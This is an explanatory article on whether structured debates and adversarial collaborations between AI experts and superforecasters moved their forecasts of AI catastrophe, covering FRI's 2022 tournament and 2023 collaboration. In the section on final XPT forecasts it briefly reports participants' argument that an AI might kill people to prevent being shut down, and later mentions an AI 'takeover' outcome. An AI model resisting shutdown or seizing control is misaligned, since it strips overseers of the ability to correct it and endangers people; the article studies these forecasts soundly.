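# Do adversarial collaborations and public debates change forecasts of AI risk?

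## Who disagrees about AI risk, and what counts as changing a mind?

Forecasts of AI risk are estimates of when machines will match human professionals, how that will affect the economy, and how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Informed people's estimates of the probability of extinction differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Since 2022, researchers have brought the two sides together in tournaments, moderated collaborations and debates, and recorded their forecasts before and after. These projects test the old hope that people who reason carefully and share what they know will move closer to agreement.

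### The two sides

Many AI specialists and AI safety researchers give catastrophe a substantial probability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites estimates of 20% from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a longer list, which includes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46% and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%. These estimates are not directly comparable, because many people on the list gave no time frame, and some meant extinction while others meant a permanent loss of human control.

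Surveys at least keep the wording fixed. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces both figures. A minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean, while half said 5% or less, so computer scientists are on both sides of this dispute.

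The lower estimates come mainly from superforecasters, generalists with a top record of accuracy on short-range questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues coined the term during tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, and applied it to roughly the best 2% of forecasters each year. Volunteers gave probabilities for elections, wars and treaties, mostly less than a year ahead. The organizers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 and a forecast of 50% gets 0.25.

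Nobody has a track record on questions about 2100, and it is unclear how far skill at forecasting elections carries over to them. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 nearer-term questions about AI and other global risks, which resolved by mid-2025. FRI ran the main studies of whether people who disagree about AI risk can persuade each other. It calls people "concerned" if they put the chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 above about 10%, and "skeptics" if they put it under 1%. Some skeptics dislike the label. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", as quoted in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the report on a 2023 collaboration between the two groups.

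### Timing, growth and catastrophe

People often run together three disputes: when powerful AI arrives, how much it changes the economy, and whether it causes a catastrophe.

Experts and superforecasters now give similar timelines for advanced AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports spring 2026 results from FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert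 expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expected faster progress on software, with AI completing eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, so they are a broader group than FRI's "concerned". But the concerned and the skeptics of 2023 had also agreed, at about 90%, that AI would beat humans at most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, including how long AI would take to displace humans as the main force shaping the future.

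Experts disagree about economic growth mostly because they differ over what highly capable AI would do, rather than how soon it will exist. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compared academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. The median member of every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, a little above the usual official projections. Their forecasts differ more when they assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing humans at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave that scenario a 14% chance of being the closest match to reality, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. In that scenario, the median economist forecasts growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 and the median AI expert 5.3%, as Morningstar's *AI Isn't the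 Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports. Some of FRI's skeptics also argue that a long tail of tasks will still need people even when AI can do most cognitive work.

The gap is widest on catastrophe. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that in FRI's 2022 tournament AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. A forecaster can expect AGI within ten years and still think extinction very unlikely, or expect AGI in 2070 and still worry about extinction. So a person who brings their AGI date forward by a decade has changed their mind about timing, but not necessarily about risk.

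### Kahneman's proposal

Adversarial collaboration comes from psychology. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman hated the usual form of academic controversy, in which opponents trade critiques, replies and rejoinders. In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he called this "angry science", in which critics refute the weakest argument in a caricature of their opponent and hardly anyone concedes anything. He wanted opponents to design together an experiment that would settle their disagreement.

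Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published the first full protocol for adversarial collaboration. An *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had done much the same in 1988. The two sides agree on a study and say beforehand which results would change their minds, at least to some extent. An arbiter records these predictions, so that nobody can misremember them, and controls the data. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose one more. The two sides publish jointly, with separate discussions where they still differ.

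The dispute in 2001 was about Linda, a fictional woman with a history of left-wing activism. Many people judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig suspected that people misread the word "and", taking "bank tellers and feminists" to cover members of either group. He predicted that the error would disappear with the clearer phrase "and are", while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, asked students how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. When the students also had to judge an unrelated occupation, their average estimates were 24.6 for bank tellers and 40.2 for the "and are" description, as Kahneman expected. Without the extra item, the averages were 21.4 and 21.8, as Hertwig expected. After a third experiment, in which five extra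 items brought the error back, both men conceded some points but kept their theories.

This would not have surprised Kahneman, who had earlier run several such tests with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. Each would agree that a certain result would refute their view, see that result, and within minutes find a reason why it didn't refute their view after all. Kahneman joked that people gain 15 IQ points when they get an unwelcome result. He expected even successful collaborations to change few minds, but he valued such work because it shows everyone else the weak points of both theories.

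Adversarial collaboration has to be adapted for AI risk, because no experiment can show in advance what will happen by 2100. FRI asked its participants to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts of catastrophe, and preferably ones that would resolve by 2030. This approach depends heavily on people predicting how they would react to evidence they have not seen, and Kahneman's experience with Treisman suggests that people are bad at this.

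Other ways of arguing put participants under different pressures than an adversarial collaboration does. In a staged debate, the speakers try to win over an audience, and any votes taken before and after measure only the listeners' opinions. Kahneman complained in the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Psychologist's Studio* that onlookers at academic controversies "keep points like a boxing match". He told Big Think that a collaborator has to be willing to accept a draw. A written exchange allows more care than a debate, but each author still chooses which points to answer. The 2022 tournament paid people for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments, so they had a reason to change others' minds but no particular reason to agree on a test.

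### Four tests for a change of mind

Mellers and colleagues did not measure success by agreement. Forecasting projects can set a higher standard because they have each person's numerical forecast from before and after the discussion. The size of any change matters, as do its direction relative to the other side, its cause, and whether it lasts.

The size of a change in a forecast depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose Ruth lowers her probability of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, and Owen raises his from 0.1% to 1%. Ruth's change is larger in percentage points (5 versus 0.9), even though Owen's probability rose tenfold and hers fell by only a quarter.

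| | Before | After | Change in percentage points | After ÷ before | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20% | 15% | −5 | 0.75 | −0.35 |
| Owen | 0.1% | 1% | +0.9 | 10 | +2.31 |

The gap shrank by 5.9 percentage points, from 19.9 to 14, and Ruth accounted for 5 of them. But Owen's forecast grew tenfold, while Ruth's fell by only a quarter. The last column uses log odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p), so Ruth's initial 20% is odds of 0.25. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale the gap shrank from 5.52 to 2.86, and Owen accounted for about 87% of the change.

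Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives a reason to measure changes in forecasts in log odds. A forecaster multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence would be if catastrophe were coming than if it were not. On a log scale this multiplication becomes addition, so evidence shifts the log odds of everyone who agrees on its likelihood ratio by the same amount, wherever they start. Suppose Ruth and Owen, at their original 20% and 0.1%, both see evidence to which they assign a likelihood ratio of 3. Ruth moves to 43% and Owen to 0.3%. Their gap in percentage points more than doubles, although they agree about what the evidence is worth, while their gap in log odds stays the same.

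The right scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points are better for deciding how much money to spend on prevention, because the expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. For that purpose, Ruth's five-point change matters more than Owen's 0.9. Log odds are better for judging how strongly an argument affected someone, though they magnify noise at low probabilities. For example, a skeptic who wavers between 0.1% and 0.2% out of indifference has doubled the odds.

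Forecasts from both groups are needed to tell whether they moved closer together. In LEAP, the same people rated twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale that runs up to 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. If the experts' average had also risen by 0.39, both groups would have updated but the gap would not have changed. The averages also hide larger individual changes, as 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a full point and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

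LEAP surveys its panelists without having them argue with each other, so those shifts show how much forecasts can drift without organized persuasion. This makes cause the hardest of the four to establish. A two-month project in a year of fast AI progress will record updates that the news would have produced anyway. A comparison group of similar people who forecast twice without arguing in between would solve this problem. Asking people why they moved is easier but less reliable. Kahneman thought that people mostly believe their reasons because they already believe the conclusion, and he used himself as an example. After failed replications, he publicly retracted a chapter on behavioral priming, but he could not name one important opinion that had changed as a result.

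To check whether a change of mind lasts, researchers have to ask people again once they are no longer in company or getting attention. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, for example, reports a lasting drop in belief among people who discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI chatbot.

### Why theory predicts agreement

Kahneman's low expectations seem to conflict with a famous theorem in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Two people start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has any private information. Each then learns something different and forms a new probability, called a posterior, for some event. If the two posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition. Each person must know the other's posterior, know that the other knows theirs, know that the other knows that they know, and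 so on without end.

The proof treats each person's information as dividing the possible states of the world into cells, where the person knows only which cell contains the truth. The smallest set of states that both people commonly know to contain the truth is made up of whole cells for each person. If the first person's posterior for an event is common knowledge, it must be the same in every one of their cells inside that set, so the average over the whole set is the same number. The same holds for the second person. Both averages are the probability of the same event, given the same set and a shared prior, so the two posteriors must be equal.

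Aumann's illustration uses a coin of unknown bias. Two people who at first consider every bias equally likely each toss it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3; the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other has tossed the coin, one exchange may not be enough, but they can keep announcing revised numbers until they agree.

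Real disputants fail these conditions in several ways, and one is that the concerned and the skeptics do not seem to share a prior. Rosenberg and colleagues found that skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Aumann doubted that the theorem settles whether rational people can have different priors. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that they cannot, and that different probabilities must come from different information. On his view, a long enough exchange ought to close the gap over AI. If the priors really differ, only a great deal of shared evidence could bring the two sides together, and there are few historical cases that both accept as comparable.

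People who disagree also doubt each other's reasoning. Aumann noted that people who respect one another may still suspect each other of systematic bias. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argued that most disagreement comes partly from people assuming they reason better than others, even though they condemn that assumption when someone else makes it.

Common knowledge is just as hard to achieve. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, pointed out that it is difficult to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge in a group. A posted probability does not show the evidence or thought behind it. In Aumann's example, one toss that lands heads and four tosses with three heads lead to the same estimate of 2/3. Similarly, a skeptic's 0.1% may reflect ten minutes of thought or eighty hours.

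## Did months of paid argument bring forecasters together in 2022?

FRI first tried to get the two sides to persuade each other in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Forecasters had to explain their numbers to people who disagreed with them, and the best explanations won money. AI experts and superforecasters both became less worried during the tournament, but when it ended, the experts still thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

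### Four stages and several kinds of reward

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described the tournament's origins to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger and Tetlock applied for funding in 2021, soon after the philosopher Toby Ord published a table of estimated risks to humanity in *The Precipice*. Many people cited the table, but it gave only Ord's own forecasts. Karger could find no study that had asked many people about all the main risks using the same wording. The organizers spent about six months on definitions. They defined "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

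The organizers recruited two groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future", in the words of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some summaries swap these numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the main AI questions, so there must have been more than 80 of them. The experts included 32 on AI, 12 on nuclear weapons, 12 on biological risks, 9 on climate and 15 who studied long-run risks in general. The experts were volunteers rather than a random sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

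In the first stage, participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organizers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members argued and revised again. In the last stage, each team read other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Participants did all of this in writing on an online platform, producing more than five million words of explanation. They debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on them, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

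The organizers could pay directly for accuracy only on short-range questions. They set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a scoring rule under which forecasters do best by stating their true beliefs. Questions about dates as late as 2100 resolve too late for such bonuses, so the long-range questions used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned rewards for getting those predictions right. FRI had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public with questions that would soon resolve. One group had no incentive, another earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for matching superforecasters' forecasts. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the group with no incentive.

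Persuasion had its own prizes. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

None of these payments rewarded agreement. A superforecaster could win a payment by correctly predicting that experts would say 3%, while still believing the experts were wrong. The headline forecasts for 2100 also carried no direct payment. Rose Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with FRI, counts the long-range forecasts as incentivized, but the incentive applied to predictions of other people's forecasts.

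### Where the forecasts ended

Hadshar gives these final medians for AI, from 88 superforecasters and 29 or 30 AI experts:

| | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

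The relative gap between the groups is smaller for later dates. The experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, about 37 times by 2050 and about 8 times by 2100. The 2030 ratio deserves little weight because it compares tiny numbers, but the pattern suggests that the groups disagreed partly about how soon AI would become dangerous.

Superforecasters ranked the threats differently for catastrophe and extinction. For catastrophe by 2100, they put nuclear weapons first at 4%, ahead of AI at 2.13% and biological risks at 1.8%. For extinction, they put AI first at 0.38%, followed by nuclear weapons at 0.074% and biological risks at 0.012%. (The biological figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because funders worried about spreading dangerous information.) A nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity and still leave billions of survivors.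 Many participants thought a hostile AI would also leave survivors, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Others answered that an AI might kill people to prevent them from shutting it down, or use up resources that humans need to live.

Experts on nuclear weapons were also more worried than superforecasters about their own subject, and put the risk of extinction from it at 0.5%. But both groups put the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes at about 0.004%. Karger concluded that experts do not exaggerate every small probability. Forecasters can calculate a base rate for natural disasters from a long record, but they have no such record for AI.

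People who gave high forecasts for one risk also tended to give high forecasts for the others. They may be gloomy by temperament, or they may hold a considered view that civilization is fragile. Karger saw no way to tell these explanations apart with the tournament's data.

The groups agreed more about what to do than about how likely the risks were. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. The gap in probabilities still matters for other decisions. Clancy used the XPT forecasts to estimate whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, and the results depended heavily on which group's forecasts went into the calculation.

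### How far they moved

Before any discussion, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap fell by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but by only about 18% in log odds, from 2.54 to 2.09. It narrowed because the experts lowered their estimate, and the superforecasters partly offset this by lowering theirs too.

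Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash". The gap also narrowed for AI extinction by 2050 and for extinction from any cause. Too few people had given early forecasts on the short-range questions for the researchers to measure a change.

Argument may not have caused even the movement on AI. The change is statistically significant by the usual test, but that test assumes the forecasts are independent, and these forecasters had spent months talking to one another. Karger suggested that experts may have been reacting to news, as AI safety was getting more attention at the time. The tournament had no comparison group, so nobody can separate the effect of argument from the effect of news.

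Dropout makes the change even harder to interpret. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The final medians cover at least 29 of the 32 AI experts, so they probably include the last forecasts of some who left early. Those people never heard the later arguments, so the medians may understate how much the full discussion would have moved the experts. Karger doubted that dropout made much difference, because the people who stayed did not change their minds much either.

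Individuals did sometimes change their views when a teammate pointed out something they had missed. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took AI risk seriously, met someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey recommended the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the other forecaster came to see the problem as solvable. Appeals to authority were less persuasive. Karger watched experts justify a forecast by citing Ord's book and superforecasters reply that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and such exchanges made no progress.

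### Why so few people changed their minds

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of the forecasters were still unfamiliar with the case for AI risk. The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, when few people outside the field had thought about the subject. But if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle to agreement, superforecasters should have become more worried after meeting the experts, and instead their median forecast fell. They also predicted the experts' forecasts about as well as the experts themselves did, so the experts' level of worry did not surprise them.

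The participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to be less worried than the rest. Among the top fifth by reciprocal score, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. This is weak evidence, since the experts' figure comes from five people, and superforecasters scored well partly by predicting one another. People can also predict what number someone will give without understanding why. Still, these results give Alexander's explanation little support.

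McCluskey complained that few participants had real expertise in machine learning. The experts did include well-published AI researchers from leading universities and companies, which partly answers the complaint. But superforecasters outnumbered AI experts by almost three to one, and most of the experts on the merged teams worked on subjects other than AI. The records could show whether superforecasters changed their forecasts more on teams with more machine-learning researchers, although a difference might also reflect who else was on those teams.

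McCluskey's second explanation is easier to test against the data. Many superforecasters saw the recent advances as more of the hype that had preceded earlier disappointments with AI. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful it would become this century. The groups' median dates for advanced AI were fairly close, 2046 for experts and 2060 for superforecasters. They differed much more over its effect on the economy. Experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 or 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more.

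A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that this dispute had gone the experts' way. Hadshar reports the results for the 78 superforecasters and roughly two dozen experts who answered:

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| If AI can fully replace human labor by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
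| If world output jumps by over 15% in a year by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

In log odds, the assumption about output removes about half of the gap, as McCluskey guessed, while the assumption about labor removes only about a sixth. With so few experts, that difference may be noise. The questions with these assumptions also lacked a definition of "extinction" and any requirement that AI cause it. Still, when superforecasters assumed that AI would be extremely powerful, their estimates remained well below the experts', so doubts about its power cannot fully explain the gap.

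Another criticism is that the background material may have pulled the experts' forecasts toward 5%. The organizers gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%, and the experts' median for extinction began at 6%. One participant, whose own forecast was 22%, suspected that others treated the 10% in Ord's book as the extreme position and did not want to exceed it.

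FRI's survey of the public shows how easily such numbers shift. Several hundred people recruited online first gave a median 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. When the researchers showed them the probabilities of some known rare events and asked again, the median fell to 1 in 30 million. In a later version the researchers removed the rarest of the examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. By September 2024 FRI had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters.

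Anchoring could therefore have distorted both groups' forecasts, but it does not easily explain the gap between them. Everyone had the same list, and a shared anchor should bring forecasts closer together. Anchoring would explain the gap only if the list influenced experts much more than superforecasters. We cannot tell from the tournament whether it did, because no participants forecast without the list.

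Many participants blamed the discussions themselves. One of them, Damien Laird, wrote afterwards that engagement was shallow and activity faded. McCluskey thought the persuasion stages, which lasted almost three months, produced little after the first couple of weeks. The organizers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 questions each and encouraged them to look at more, so few had time to examine the dispute over AI thoroughly. Another participant recalled that by the time the experts and superforecasters met, everyone had been working for months and the rules no longer required them to post. Others wanted calls instead of comment threads.

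Karger agreed with some of this. He read along as an administrator and found some conversations excellent, while others "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He would have asked fewer questions and given the debates more structure. But he pointed out that critics can say the participants in any study should have tried harder, and that these participants had engaged more deeply than the experts in earlier surveys.

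Researchers can use the tournament's records to check whether the people who wrote and read the most also changed their forecasts the most. That comparison would not establish whether participating more changes forecasts, because eager participants may be more open-minded, or more stubborn, to begin with. Finding out whether closer engagement would help required a new study with fewer people and a single subject. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to argue only about AI.

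## How far did forecasts move in the 2023 adversarial collaboration?

The 22 participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 on one central question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Judging by the participants' own explanations, the drop in the concerned group seems to have had more to do with the news than with anything the skeptics told them.

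Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his colleague Josh Rosenberg led the new study, which FRI designed partly to answer the XPT's critics.

### Choosing the two sides

All 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the XPT, where each had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. FRI picked people who had written good explanations and worked well with others, in the judgment of its researchers or of fellow participants. The skeptics had already had months in 2022 to argue with people who worried about AI. Because FRI chose them for their low forecasts, it may have left out the superforecasters who were easiest to persuade, who could have raised their forecasts during those months.

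For the concerned group, FRI looked for people it expected to forecast above 10% and to argue constructively. It first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, to suggest names. Then it searched more widely among AI safety researchers and among generalists who knew the field, such as people at the research groups Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several recruits had strong public records on short-range forecasts, so the study's two sides were not simply good forecasters and AI experts.

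Open Philanthropy also funded the project with a $150,000 grant. Its staff recommended reading for the skeptics, and it was one of three organizations whose experts answered their questions. A funder with a known view therefore helped choose the concerned side's participants, reading and speakers. This probably strengthened that side's case, as the XPT's critics had wanted, so it hardly explains why the skeptics held to their forecasts. It could have affected the concerned group's forecasts more, because people whom a foundation recommends as good advocates for a view may hold it more firmly than the average AI researcher does.

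### Eight weeks of reading, writing and calls

The skeptics began with *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could make this century the most important in human history. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative research for the British government.

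The two groups argued mainly in writing, on an online forum. FRI's moderators started threads on the topics where the sides seemed to disagree most, and stepped in a few times when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with one member of the other group. The pair first summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long, and a few pairs talked without a moderator.

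FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten. The median skeptic worked 80 hours in total, the most FRI would pay for, and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics had the extra reading and the expert sessions, and they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations. Participants had one call with an opponent every two weeks, so each spent about four hours in direct conversation and the rest of the time reading, forecasting and writing.

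The skeptics spent more than twice as many hours on the project as the worried participants, and in effect took a short course in the other side's arguments. The project was therefore a better test of whether skeptics can become worried than of the reverse. If the skeptics had lacked only good arguments and enough time in 2022, their forecasts should have risen noticeably.

FRI also departed from Kahneman's protocol, in which the opponents write up the results together. FRI's researchers wrote the report, gave every participant an alias, and asked participants for corrections where possible.

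### How much the numbers changed

Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. A collapse counted only if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, about a hundredth of its present level, or the population stayed below 1 million, for at least a million years. The two groups gave these probabilities that AI would cause such an event by 2100:

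| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The size of the convergence depends on the measure:

| Gap between the groups | Start | End | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
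| Medians, log odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% |
| Means, percentage points | 27.9 | 23.3 | 16% |
| Means, log odds | 4.29 | 4.21 | 2% |

The drop in the concerned group's median accounts for almost all of the narrowing between the two groups' medians in percentage points. It accounts for about 60% in log odds, because the skeptics' rise from 0.10% to 0.12% increased their odds by a fifth. The concerned group's median was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 167 times at the end.

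The skeptics' median forecast rose slightly, but their mean fell by 0.08 percentage points, away from the other group's. One skeptic can account for the fall. No skeptic finished above 2%, so the one who began at 3% must have dropped by at least one point, which alone would lower the mean of a group of 11 by at least 0.09 points. The lowest forecast was one in a billion at the start and one in a million at the end. In log odds, that change is larger than the gap between the two groups' medians, but it would not affect any practical decision.

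Counting people avoids some of these problems. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, five left them unchanged, and nobody raised one. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one did not change, and one went up only by correcting a typing error in the first forecast. The skeptics therefore show no clear direction, but the concerned participants moved down. If each of the six who moved had been equally likely to go up or down, there would have been a 1 in 64 chance of all six going down. But a single event during those two months could have moved several of them at once.

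The two groups' forecasts never overlapped, but at the end the most worried skeptic was at 2% and the least worried concerned participant was at 2.4%. One skeptic had started at 3% and one concerned participant at 4%, so both groups included people whose forecasts did not fit their label.

With 11 people on each side, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, so one person changing their mind can shift it. The forecasts were also rough. One concerned participant, under the alias Stella, called theirs a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and others said much the same. A person who thinks in round numbers may hardly distinguish 20% from 25%. FRI compared forecasts from the start and end of the eight weeks, so its comparison cannot show whether the changes lasted.

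In the XPT, the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI extinction narrowed by about half in percentage points and 18% in log odds, while the gap in the 2023 collaboration narrowed by only 20% and 8%. The comparison is loose, because the XPT asked about extinction alone, lost half of its experts, and did not select people for disagreeing. Still, if shallow discussion had been the main thing keeping the sides apart in 2022, the 2023 project should have narrowed the gap more than the XPT did, because it was smaller and more closely moderated.

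The strict definition of catastrophe somewhat exaggerated the disagreement between the two sides. FRI also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity, roughly 5 billion people, within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic gave this 1%, well above the figure for existential catastrophe, and the median concerned participant gave it 32%. Many skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill the last survivors, which partly explains their low forecasts for existential catastrophe, but the two groups' medians were still 31 percentage points apart on this less extreme outcome.

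### Argument or news?

The project took place in spring 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, when regulators and the public were beginning to react. When FRI asked participants why they had changed their forecasts, three of the six concerned participants who had lowered theirs cited the political response.

One of the three went from 60% to 30%, citing a shift in public consciousness that made a coordinated slowdown more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because people with influence were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% because they had come to think that at least the European Union and the United States would probably pass useful regulation. Together they came down by 38 percentage points, 30 of which came from the first person. The concerned group's 11 forecasts fell by about 51 points in total, so these three people account for roughly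 three quarters of the fall in the group's mean.

Two of the other three gave different reasons, and the third gave none. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. This change is the most likely to have come from the project itself, since the concerned side relied heavily on that comparison and the skeptics had reason to question it. The other moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that people might survive, which lowers the forecast but doesn't necessarily mean expecting a better future. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary had a similar objection to the question, and estimated that extinction made up perhaps a fifth of the probability of extremely bad outcomes from AI.

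Taken at face value, these explanations imply that argument accounted for very little of the change, but they may understate its effect. Skeptics repeatedly told the concerned group that people would react to danger, and that forecasts based on technology alone left this out. The participant who went from 21% to 18% wrote that the change came from "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation", which had hardly figured in their original model. News of regulation may have prompted that thought, or a skeptic may have, or the news may have persuaded someone whom a skeptic had already taught to look for it. Kahneman warned that people are poor judges of what changes their minds. They can also misjudge what will change their minds in future, as most of the concerned group had predicted that new policies would barely change their forecasts.

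Like the XPT, the project had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the discussions changed forecasts and how much the news did. AI safety researchers who never spoke to a skeptic might have stayed at 25%, or the news alone might have brought them down by the same five points. The discussions may also have had a larger effect than the totals suggest, because GPT-4 might have pushed some people's forecasts up while their opponents were talking them down.

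### Could each side state the other's case?

Perhaps the two sides did not move because they never understood each other. To check this, FRI surveyed everyone at the end of the project, asking for the best three arguments on each side. Its researchers grouped the answers by theme and compared the arguments each side gave for its own view with the arguments its opponents gave for that view.

| Argument | Made by | Did the other side's summaries include it? |
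|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 needs many separate things to go wrong | Skeptics | Yes |
| Killing every human is very hard | Skeptics | Yes |
| Theory deserves little weight without real examples | Skeptics | Yes |
| People will probably manage to control AI | Skeptics | Yes |
| There is little evidence that AIs would want to harm large numbers of people | Skeptics | Only in passing |
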